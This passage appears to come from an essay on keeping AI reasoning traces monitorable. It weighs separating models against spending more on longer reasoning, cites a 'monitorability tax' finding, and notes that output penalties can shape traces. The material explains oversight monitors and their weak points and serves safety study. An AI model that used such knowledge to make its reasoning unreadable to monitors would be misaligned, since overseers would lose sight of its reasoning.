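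How much latency, compute and capability a developer would give up to separate the models depends on how far its safety case relies on traces. OpenAI has a stronger motive to do so than Anthropic. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) call trace monitoring an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Redwood Research observed that Anthropic didn't rely much on traces for the claims in its risk report, and inferred that keeping them monitorable was not a top priority there. Neither position amounts to a plan to separate the models, and OpenAI could meet a public commitment to monitor traces with a single model.

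A developer willing to spend more on monitoring could spend it on longer reasoning instead of the split. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model given more time to reason can often nearly match the capability of a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model's traces are much easier to monitor, but its answers take more compute overall, a tradeoff they call the monitorability tax. A developer can adopt this approach by changing a setting and switching to another of its existing models, whereas the split requires a new way of training. The two measures compete for the same budget but address different problems, since longer reasoning doesn't stop an output penalty from affecting the trace. OpenAI has published measurements of longer reasoning on its own models, while a developer considering the split would have to rely on experiments with models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.
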